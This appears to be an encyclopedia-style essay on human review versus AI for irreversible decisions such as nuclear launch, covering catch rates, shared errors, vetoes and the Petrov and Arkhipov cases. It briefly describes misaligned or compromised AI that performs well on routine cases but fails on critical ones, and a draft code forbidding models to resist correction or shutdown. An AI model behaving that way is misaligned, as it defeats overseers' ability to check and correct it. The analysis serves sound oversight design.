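# Whether human judgment is a better safeguard than AI for irreversible decisions

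## What counts as an irreversible decision and as a human safeguard

A *human-decision requirement* is a rule that a person must take or approve a given kind of decision. Governments and companies write such rules mainly for irreversible acts, and the standard example is launching a nuclear weapon. The rules have become more important as artificial intelligence (AI) has moved into the work that precedes these acts, such as reading radar data or drafting intelligence reports. Many supporters assume that involving a person makes catastrophe less likely. This is an empirical claim that could be false, or true only for some decisions and some ways of dividing the work between people and AI. Apart from its effect on error rates, a requirement might also be worth keeping because people may accept a grave decision more readily from a human official, and because somebody ought to answer for it afterwards.

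Nuclear early warning shows why it is hard to settle by reasoning alone whether humans or AI are the better safeguard. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. An AI system could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or pick out unusual readings that indicate a broken sensor. Technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms, and human analysts may not get through the same data in time. But these are mostly proposals and prototypes. Agahi also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that detecting a launch is a different task from deciding whether it is an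 attack. That decision requires an understanding of the political and military situation that an AI may lack. Advocates of human control tend to think of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's missile warning to be false.

Many real cases fit neither picture because people and machines share the work. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, US forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship that they believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They believed this because an analyst who had used AI misidentified the cargo in an "entirely false" report. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered, and one of CNN's sources thought the episode had almost started a war. No AI system had authority over any part of the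 operation. Keating reads the case as evidence against trusting in human oversight, but also notes that the public does not know how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. Somebody may well have caught it by checking, in which case the incident is also evidence for human oversight.

### Irreversible decisions and the time they allow

An *irreversible decision* is one whose main effects nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or harm. Few acts are irreversible in all their effects. When a strike destroys a bridge and kills the people on it, the deaths make it irreversible, since a government can rebuild the bridge. Circumstances also matter. Deleting a database is irreversible only if there is no backup. The point of no return can also come some time after the order. A commander can recall bombers in flight but not a ballistic missile, so a safeguard that works for the bombers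 may come too late for the missile.

Such a decision can be wrong in two ways. *Wrongful action* means carrying out an irreversible act that should not have been carried out, and *wrongful refusal* means blocking one that should have gone ahead. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that relying more on AI may produce both false positives and false negatives. In a warning system, a false positive is an alarm without an attack, which leads to wrongful action only if someone acts on it. A false negative is an attack without an alarm, which can lead to wrongful refusal.

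Refusing to act is often the safe error, because someone who declines to act today can usually act tomorrow. For example, a state whose missile submarines would survive a first strike can wait out a doubtful warning and still retaliate. But a state that keeps its missiles in fixed silos may lose them by waiting, and an official who refuses to evacuate a town below a failing dam has also made an irreversible decision.

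How much a person can contribute depends heavily on the time available. A leader has only minutes to respond to a missile warning, because an intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, a missile from a nearby submarine takes less, and detection and briefing use up part of that time. The leader can ask whether different sensors agree and perhaps hear one more opinion, but cannot go back to the raw data. People making this decision are already judging information that machines have processed, since, as Agahi notes, existing early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches.

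These few minutes are partly a result of policy, because under launch on warning a state must fire before the incoming warheads land. SIPRI argues that fear of falling behind in military AI may push a state towards launch on warning. If so, AI could shorten the time for human judgment even where the rules reserve the decision for a human.

Reviewers of a planned military strike or a crewed rocket launch have hours or days in which they can re-examine the evidence, call someone who knows the site, or postpone. They can have much less time for each decision when there are many to review. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. At that rate, reviewers may have only minutes for each target, unless planners have done the work in advance or many reviewers divide it among them.

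Some irreversible decisions take months or years, such as releasing an organism that will spread by itself through the wild or giving AI systems lasting authority. That leaves time for trials, expert committees and public argument, and the relevant human judgment is that of institutions rather than of an officer at a console. But nobody can fully test the main effect beforehand, and there may never be a single identifiable decision. For example, an agency might let AI systems do a task, then stop training staff to do it, then lose the last people who knew how. It may then have given up its authority for good without anyone having ordered it.

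### Four arrangements, and the difference between a veto and a power to start

A person and an AI system can share an irreversible decision in four basic ways.

| Arrangement | Who can start the act | Who can block it | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | The person | The person | No act |
| An AI decides alone | The AI | The AI | The AI's choice stands |
| An AI advises and a person decides | The person | The person | No act |
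| Both must agree | Neither without the other | Either | No act |

When an AI advises a person on a decision, its advice may determine what the person knows about the case, as the report on the Chinese ship did. The AI has no more formal power than if the person decided alone, but the formal power to decide gives little control to someone who has only one version of the facts.

Requiring agreement gives each side a *veto*, the power to block an action but not to start one. Someone who holds only a veto can wrongly refuse an action but cannot cause a wrongful one. Adding a veto therefore never increases the number of actions carried out, though it may stop rightful actions along with wrongful ones, in proportions that depend on how the two judges err. Petrov is famous for holding back, as is Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer remembered for opposing the use of a nuclear torpedo in 1962.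 Their cases are evidence about the value of a human veto, but much weaker evidence about whether a person should be able to start a nuclear war alone.

Military writers draw a related distinction between a person "in the loop" and a person "on the loop". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* cites the US Defense Department's 2012 definition, under which a person is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person on the loop can stop the weapon, but it does not need their consent to fire. If the operator is distracted, cut off or too slow, the weapon therefore fires when the person is on the loop but not when they are in it. This difference is large for decisions that allow only minutes, yet the phrase "human control" can cover both arrangements.

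European law contains examples of each. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act calls for overseers of high-risk systems to be able to halt them with a "stop" button or something similar, which puts those people on the loop. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, software that recognises people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the machine and both people must agree. EU or national law may treat this double check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are arguably the settings where a false match does a person the most harm.

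The fourth arrangement also gives the machine a veto over the person, which public rules barely address. The national pledges that the Arms Control Association has collected deal with the danger that a machine starts a launch, and none mentions an AI system that could block a human launch order.

### When a second judge helps

A human reviewer prevents wrongful action only by disagreeing with the machine when it is wrong. The *catch rate* is the share of the machine's wrongful approvals that the reviewer stops. A reviewer who stops nine in ten is a strong safeguard, while one who stops one in twenty mostly adds delay. How much protection a reviewer adds depends largely on whether the reviewer and the machine have *independent errors*, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Their errors are not independent when they share a *common cause*, a single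 fault that misleads both at once. If a broken sensor feeds both the computer's assessment and the officer's screen, the officer's agreement adds almost no protection.

People's attitudes to machines also affect the catch rate. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or the absence of it, even when other available evidence contradicts it, so a reviewer prone to it lets wrongful actions through. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, and a reviewer with this aversion will tend to block rightful actions as well as wrongful ones. *Rubber-stamp approval* is formal human approval without a real examination of the case. It doesn't have to come from a bias, since a reviewer with too many cases may not have time to examine each one.

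An AI may also be wrong in ways that its ordinary record does not reveal. A *misaligned AI* pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. A *compromised AI* has been altered, deceived or secretly directed by someone with no right to control it. Either might perform very well on routine cases and fail on a critical one, so high average accuracy is poor evidence that the human check is unnecessary.

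A person who judges less accurately than an AI system may still be worth adding as a second check, provided the two err on different cases. It is therefore a mistake to compare only their accuracy. Who should bear responsibility for the outcome is a separate question, since a society might want a named official to answer for a launch even if a machine would have chosen better.

### What requirements are for, and where they stand in late 2026

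Requiring a human to make a decision may reduce the risk of error. It may also provide *legitimacy*, meaning that the decision is acceptable to those subject to it because of who made it and how, or *accountability*, meaning that someone must answer for the decision and others can sanction them for it. Official texts differ in which of these they emphasise. Under the EU AI Act, the stated aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The nuclear powers put more emphasis on responsibility. In documents that the Arms Control Association quotes, China wrote in November 2025 that human beings must "take the ultimate responsibility", and Russia in December 2024 described the human decision-maker as bearing responsibility for using force. Proof that people are poor at checking machines would seriously weaken the European rationale but would affect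 the Russian one less.

As of December 2026, the main commitments to human control concern nuclear weapons, high-risk AI and the correction and shutdown of AI models. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). By the Arms Control Association's account, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made commitments or statements of this kind: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 of the EU AI Act will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the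 safety laws in Annex I. Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026 would require its own models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

The nuclear pledges sound similar but differ in scope. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and the Trump administration repeated the American pledge in May 2026. That wording includes the stage at which a leader receives information from analysts and machines. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could write the whole assessment on which a president has minutes to act without violating it.

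The states also disagree on vocabulary. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control", a phrase that Russia wants to keep out of international agreements because it has no clear definition in international law. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the progress since 2024 modest and the Chinese commitment a valuable first step. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says more bluntly that the nuclear-armed states have no accountability mechanisms behind the principle and have held no sustained talks on how each would put it into practice.

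## What probability theory says about adding a human check

A simple formula gives the protection that a human reviewer adds. Suppose that an AI system examines every proposed act, that a human reviewer then examines whatever the AI has approved, and that an act goes ahead only if both approve. On average,

wrongful actions = D × m × (1 − c)

where D is the number of proposed acts that would be disasters, m is the share of these that the AI wrongly approves, and c is the reviewer's catch rate.

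If 100 of 10,000 proposed acts would be disasters and an AI wrongly approves 5 of those 100, a reviewer who catches 60% of the AI's misses stops 3 and leaves 2. A reviewer who catches only 10% leaves 4.5 on average, hardly better than no reviewer.

This calculation doesn't use the reviewer's average accuracy. Suppose the first reviewer, working alone, would stop 60 of the 100 disasters, while the AI stops 95. Adding this reviewer to the AI still cuts the number of disasters that get through by more than half. A reviewer who also stopped 95 when working alone, but missed the same 5 as the AI, would add nothing.

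Improving the AI may prevent more disasters than adding a reviewer. An AI that misses only 1% of disasters lets through 1 in 100 with no human check, half as many as the weaker AI and the good reviewer let through together. Adding the reviewer to the better AI reduces this to 0.4, so someone who cares only about preventing disasters would use both. But the comparison depends on the 1% figure, and testers can rarely run enough realistic trials to establish such a low failure rate for situations that almost never occur.

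### Errors that both judges make

Engineers multiply failure rates to estimate risks that are far too small to confirm in a laboratory. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of backup systems in aviation, gives the example of two components that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

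The failures are often not independent. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket broke up after its guidance computer and an identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other. In both, the software had produced a number too big for it to handle.

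Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for errors that escape two judges:

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the probability that the first judge makes an error in a given situation, t is the probability that the second judge then misses it, and E means the average over all situations. The product is the escape rate if the two judges err independently. The covariance is positive when the second judge tends to miss errors in the same situations where the first tends to make them. It is usually positive even for judges who share no equipment or training, because some situations are hard for everybody.

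In the example above, suppose that half of the AI's 5 errors come from false data that also fool the reviewer who catches 60% of errors. Those 2.5 errors all get through, and the reviewer stops 60% of the other 2.5, so 3.5 disasters remain. The reviewer is as skilled as before but now catches only 30% of the AI's errors. Ghanem proposes measuring this problem by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on errors that testers have planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Here it is 70% divided by 40%, or 1.75.

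Adding any number of reviewers who see the same false data cannot bring the total below 2.5. In the NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and that going beyond two or three identical units usually gains little. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses panels of reviewers, who may be people or programs, by counting the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough members to authorise an act. If three of five members must approve, and three members rely on the same stale data feed, that number is one. The paper proves that the number can remain one however large the panel grows. Adding members while still requiring only three approvals never raises it, because the original three can still authorise the act.

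A shared definition can also be a common cause of error. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two computations that used different programming languages and data structures to check figures drawn from a satellite catalogue. They agreed on seven published counts, but three of these were wrong, including one that was more than four times too high. Both computations had imported the same list of status codes, and somebody had misread what the codes meant. Two officers who apply the same mistaken criterion for a hostile launch would also tend to agree, even when they were wrong.

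The obvious remedy is to give the second judge different information. Downer mentions US Navy navigators, who compare a satellite position with bearings on known landmarks. Similarly, a reviewer who can consult another kind of sensor is more useful than an additional reviewer of the same screen. The order of work also matters. Ghanem notes that if a person reads the machine's verdict before forming a view, their errors are no longer independent of the machine's.

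Partly independent checks can still be very valuable. In an experiment that Knight and Leveson reported in 1986, programmers separately wrote 27 programs to one specification for detecting missiles. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports in its technical notes that, in such experiments, adding a second, different program still made failure 10 to 100 times less likely on average. A person and an AI plausibly differ from each other more than two programs by similarly trained programmers do, whereas a second AI model may share many of the first one's flaws.

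### The price in blocked acts

Reviewers also block acts that should go ahead. If the AI approves all 9,900 sound acts in the example and the reviewer refuses 5% of them, the result is 495 wrongful refusals. The table gives the result for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Disasters carried out | Sound acts blocked | Sound acts blocked per disaster prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5 | 0 | – |
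| AI and 60% reviewer | 2 | 495 | 165 |
| AI and 60% reviewer, half of the AI's errors shared | 3.5 | 495 | 330 |
| AI and 10% reviewer | 4.5 | 495 | 990 |
| Better AI alone | 1 | 0 | – |
| Better AI and 60% reviewer | 0.4 | 495 | 825 |

Ignoring salaries, the 60% reviewer is worth having if a disaster is more than 165 times as bad as blocking a sound act. An unjustified nuclear launch easily meets that threshold, but an AI agent's mistaken deletion of a few files may not. As the AI improves, the reviewer blocks more sound acts for each disaster prevented, because there are fewer errors to catch but the reviewer still blocks sound acts at the same rate.

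A reviewer's catch rate means little without the rate at which they refuse sound acts. Someone who blocked 5% of acts at random would catch about 5% of the errors, so a reviewer who catches 10% of the errors while refusing 5% of the sound acts is only slightly better than chance.

### Why a veto and a power to start have opposite effects

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 1986, compare two ways of organising people who screen projects and sometimes misjudge them. In a "hierarchy" a project goes ahead only if two screeners accept it in turn. In a "polyarchy" either screener can accept it alone, so a project that one has rejected gets a second chance with the other. If each accepts a given project with probability p, the chances that it goes ahead are

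hierarchy: p²

polyarchy: 1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p)

The polyarchy's probability of approval is higher by 2p(1 − p) for good and bad projects alike, so a hierarchy with the same screeners commits fewer wrongful actions but more wrongful refusals.

Giving a person a veto over an AI creates a hierarchy, and giving the person a separate power to start the act creates a polyarchy. Suppose again that the AI would approve 5 of the 100 disasters, and that the person, judging independently, would approve 40. If both must agree, 2 disasters go ahead. If either can start the act, 43 go ahead, because both refuse only 57. Compared with using the AI alone, adding the person makes the system much safer in the first case and much more dangerous in the second. These figures would be the same if the person and the AI swapped roles, so there is as much reason to consider a machine veto over a human launch order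 as a human veto over a machine.

Sah and Stiglitz point out that the two systems treat a project differently only when the screeners disagree about it, so the choice between them depends on whether disputed projects are worth carrying out on average. They are not worth it when a bad project is a catastrophe and a good one brings an ordinary benefit, so disagreement should stop the act. In theory, a person on the loop gives the same protection as a "both must agree" rule, if the objection arrives in time.

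### Why most alarms of a rare event are false

Attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false even if the warning system is very good. Suppose that an attack comes on 1 night in 100,000, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 quiet night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights one should expect 0.99 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so

P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

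An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about 99 times in 100. A record of correctly dismissed alarms is therefore weak evidence of good judgment, unless the officer would also have recognised a real attack.

Detecting 100% of attacks would barely change the chance that an alarm is real. Reducing false alarms tenfold, which is the purpose of the Northrop Grumman software described earlier, would raise it to about 9%. A second alarm from an equally good sensor would raise it to about 91% if the two sensors' errors are independent, but would leave it near 1% if the same fault set off both. A leader with only minutes to decide might therefore do best to ask whether sensors that work on different principles agree.

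Knowledge of politics can matter as much as a sensor. In a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100, a single alarm raises that chance to 91%. A well-informed person could contribute political knowledge that the warning system lacks. But a leader who wrongly believes that war is imminent will mistake a routine false alarm for a near-certain attack, so human judgment can also make a wrongful launch more likely.

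### Option value, and when waiting is the irreversible choice

Economists working on land development put a value on being able to reconsider a refusal later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in an article of the same year, considered an owner who can develop a piece of land now or leave it and decide again later. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn more about its costs and benefits in the meantime. The *option value* of waiting, in the version that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out, is

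option value = E[max(A, W)] − max(E[A], E[W])

where A is the later benefit if the land is developed and W the later benefit if it is not. The first term is what the owner can expect by learning the facts and then choosing. The second is what the owner can expect by choosing on present information. The first is never smaller, and Fisher notes that this does not depend on any dislike of risk.

For example, suppose a military strike has a 60% chance of being justified. It does 10 units of good if it is justified and 12 units of harm if it is not. Striking today is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 units on average, so a simple comparison of expected good and harm favours it. If conclusive evidence will arrive tomorrow, the commander can wait and strike only if the strike is justified, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units on average. The option value of waiting is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 units, so waiting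 is better unless a day's delay does more harm than that.

Fisher stresses that freedom to postpone a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting, and that the information has value only if the decision-maker is still free to use it. A pause for human review therefore helps if the reviewer uses it to get better evidence, but not if the case simply waits. Option value also makes wrongful refusals less harmful, since many of the 495 acts blocked in the earlier example may be approved a week later.

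The argument changes when delay is also irreversible. The OECD, in its account of cost–benefit analysis, notes that acting and not acting can both cause permanent losses, since forgone benefits may be as irrecoverable as money spent. If the chance to act will be gone tomorrow, new information will come too late to use, so waiting has no option value. The decision-maker can then only compare the expected results of acting and not acting.

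That comparison may still favour restraint. Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, and a state that waits would lose its silo-based missiles in a real attack. Launching at once makes sense only if that loss would be about a hundred times as bad as firing the missiles at a country that had not attacked. That is hard to believe, because the launch would probably start a nuclear war. For a failing dam, the comparison favours acting, because an unnecessary evacuation does far less harm than a flood that drowns a town. Requiring an official's approval before the sirens sound would make the worse error, failing to evacuate, more likely. It would be safer to let the system sound the sirens and let the official call off the evacuation.

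### When each check relies on the other

All these calculations treat the quality of each judge as fixed, but people may behave differently when they know there is a second check. Sah and Stiglitz show that this can happen even among fully rational screeners. When screeners choose their own standards, those in a hierarchy accept projects more readily than those in a polyarchy, because each knows that the other is also checking. The hierarchy is then no longer certain to reject more bad projects than the polyarchy. Looser screening may be sensible if one manager sets both standards, but it is dangerous when each screener relaxes without knowing how much the other has relaxed.

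Suppose the developers of the AI in the first example tolerate 10 wrongful approvals instead of 5 because they expect the human reviewer to catch errors. The reviewer also relies on the AI and examines cases less closely, so the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. Seven disasters now go ahead, 2 more than when the more careful AI worked alone.

The best-known warning of this kind is the political scientist Scott Sagan's 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which argued that hiring more guards for nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could make them less secure. Sagan used the term "social shirking" for people making less effort because they expect others to do the work. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Donald Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which had switches installed upside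 down although more than 100 people had reviewed it. That is a guess, and the reviewers may equally have missed the error because they relied on the same faulty documents.

Sagan's second mechanism is "overcompensation", in which people take greater risks because they have a backup. His main example, quoted at length in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, at first supported postponing the launch because cold might stiffen a rubber seal. All four senior managers changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of a second seal behind it, but the cold disabled both. Other accounts put more weight on production pressure, or on NASA's habit of accepting anomalies once its rules had classed them as tolerable.

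Sagan also argued that a backup can itself cause the disaster, as when an exploding aircraft engine destroys the others. Downer illustrates this with a hypothetical, unreliable aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four. Downer also cites Sagan's earlier finding that false indications from safety devices and backup systems in the American nuclear warning network had nearly triggered nuclear war.

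Whether adding guards improves security depends on how much each one reduces the others' effectiveness. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines Sagan's illustration of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn instead assumes that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly afterwards. If the reduction is 5%, protection rises to nearly 100%.

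Bunn adds that extra people can make each other more effective. A larger force can apply a two-person rule, so that no traitor is ever alone with something critical, and guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, reproduced two of Sagan's three mechanisms in a simulation, but a simulation cannot establish how strong they are among real guards. Bunn found no public data on that question and proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. He acknowledged that guards are likely to shirk less when they know they are being tested.

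## Cases in which an officer is credited with preventing nuclear war

Nobody has measured how often the people who check nuclear warnings catch false alarms. Supporters of human control instead cite a few crises in which an officer reportedly prevented a nuclear war, above all those involving Stanislav Petrov and Vasily Arkhipov. Several American false alarms in 1979 and 1980 are less famous but at least as informative, because officials recorded soon afterwards how people had determined that no attack was coming.

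### Petrov and the satellite alarm of September 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was covering for a sick colleague as duty commander at Serpukhov-15, the centre near Moscow that controlled the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Soviet leaders had feared an American surprise attack for some years, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

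Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH", according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). More missiles appeared, five in all, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Chatham House, a research institute in London, has reconstructed what Petrov did next, mainly from interviews he gave years later. He checked the readings from other satellites in the system, and they matched. The computer had given its warning the highest reliability rating, and bad weather prevented any visual check. The whole chain of command had perhaps 8 to 15 minutes to verify the warning. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the odds were "50/50".

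He had reasons for doubt that the computer lacked. He had learned in training that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and these few seemed to come from a single base. He had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and he knew that the satellites had been rushed into service. Even the top reliability rating made him suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach it under that night's conditions. Radar showed no missiles, though this was weak evidence in the first minutes, since ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

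Sunlight caused the false alarm. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected as much light as possible towards the sensor. This may have been the first such alignment since the system began operating the year before, so its designers may never have seen the effect.

Petrov judged well, but he was also lucky that the false alarm showed only five missiles. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches. Petrov's main argument was that nobody starts a war with five missiles, so a report of hundreds would have made the alarm more credible to him. The same argument would have led him to dismiss a small but real strike on the Soviet leadership, which Soviet leaders were worried about. Nearly all warnings of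 a rare event are false, as the earlier calculation showed, so correctly dismissing one is only modest evidence of skill.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear weapons who writes the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, thinks Soviet leaders would not have launched their missiles even if Petrov had confirmed the warning, contrary to the popular story. The computer automatically sent an alarm up the chain of command once it had classified a signal as a launch. At least three command centres stood above Petrov's: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the top leadership could decide to act.

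Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union had no policy of launch on warning, and that its geography would have made one impossible to carry out. It planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. During the 1980s it was also preparing to launch while an attack was still under way. Under either plan, its forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. A warning could at most produce a "preliminary command", which readied the forces to retaliate, and Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button."

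The argument about strategy is the better supported of the two. Chatham House also believes that the Soviet posture was to launch under attack rather than on warning. Accounts of the automatic alarm conflict. Forden says that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, whereas Podvig says that it was sent to them whatever Petrov did. An earlier publication by Forden, Podvig and Theodore Postol described automatic transmission to the General Staff only as "possible".

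Podvig nevertheless concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack, and that Petrov didn't know either. The system's designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment, so it took courage to say the computer was wrong. Petrov had no formal power to veto or start anything, and his opinion went up the chain as advice. It probably made a preliminary command less likely at a time when Soviet preparations for retaliation could have alarmed the Americans, which was a real contribution to safety but a far smaller one than the legend credits him with.

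### Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy hunted them during its blockade of the island, unaware of the nuclear torpedoes. American ships dropped small practice depth charges to signal a submarine to surface and identify itself. Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signal, but the submarine commanders say they never received it (National Security Archive, 2012).

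By 27 October the submarine B-59 had nearly exhausted its batteries, and the temperature in much of the crew's space was 45 to 50°C. The best-known account of that day is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by the man who led the radio-interception team on board. Orlov describes explosions beside the hull and duty officers fainting one after another in the bad air. After about four hours there was a stronger blast. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had failed to reach the General Staff by radio and thought war might already have begun. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready for battle, and shouted that they would die but would sink all the American ships. He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

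Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different account in a 2012 interview, which the National Security Archive (2022) published. In his version, the critical moment came after B-59 had surfaced that night. American aircraft flew low over the submarine with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky, on the conning tower, believed he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling. He called the captain back and calmed him, and Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

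These might be two separate incidents. Peace News summarises the historian Serhii Plokhy's work on the memories of two other men aboard, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov. Both said that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was under water, then changed his mind. According to Leonenko, Savitsky gave the order again after the aircraft had fired, once he had reached the control room. The signals officer then got stuck in the tower behind him. Arkhipov saw an American destroyer flashing an apology for the aircraft's behaviour and shouted down to stop the preparations. Leonenko's account contradicts Ketov's on whether the order reached the crew, but both say that Arkhipov acted on something the captain had not seen.

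Arkhipov's only known public account is much less dramatic. In a Moscow talk, *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov (1997) said that the searchlights had so dazzled the men on the bridge that the captain was physically unable to give orders. When Savitsky could see again, it "became clear" that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov did not say who had realised this or mention any role of his own. He said the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them.

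None of these accounts is ideal evidence. Arkhipov was on the tower but wanted to protect the navy's reputation, and he began his talk by attacking the newspaper article that had revealed the incident. Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov were aboard but did not witness the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine. The commanders' own draft report of December 1962 did not mention an incident on B-59. According to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order that Orlov describes. Orlov himself thought an accident with the weapon was a greater danger than an unauthorised launch.

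Arkhipov's story became famous at a conference in Havana in October 2002, where Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that the "sound bite" was that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

In many retellings, three officers had to consent to a launch and only Arkhipov refused. Peace News presents the rule as fact. Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the Russian programmes of the National Security Archive and interviewed Ketov, has also said that two other officers would have had to confirm the captain's order. But what the participants said gives the rule little support. In Orlov's account, Savitsky consulted two colleagues and then made the decision himself. The instruction Arkhipov quoted in 1997 allowed a commander to use conventional weapons on orders from the head of the navy or if the submarine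 was attacked. He mentioned no separate rule for the nuclear torpedo.

Evidence from the other submarines does not make the rule any clearer. The National Security Archive reports that the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull. But according to Burr and Blanton, the security officer for the weapon on B-130 warned the captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Arkhipov was on B-59 only because the brigade's staff had spread out among the submarines. *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea*, by B-36's commander, Dubivko, places the brigade's commander on B-4 and Arkhipov, its chief of staff, on B-59. If B-59 needed Arkhipov's consent, B-36 and B-130 must have had a different rule or a different third officer. Arkhipov may have had a formal veto, or he may equally have had only his rank and powers of persuasion.

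In every version, the danger came from people's actions, not from a false computer warning. A captain under extreme strain misread the situation, and American crews made that mistake more likely. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer USS Beale, recalled that he and his shipmates resented being limited to practice charges, so they packed live hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes that released the pin under water. On the same day, two Soviet generals in Cuba ordered an American U-2 spy plane shot down on their own initiative, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff mistook this for a deliberate escalation by Moscow.

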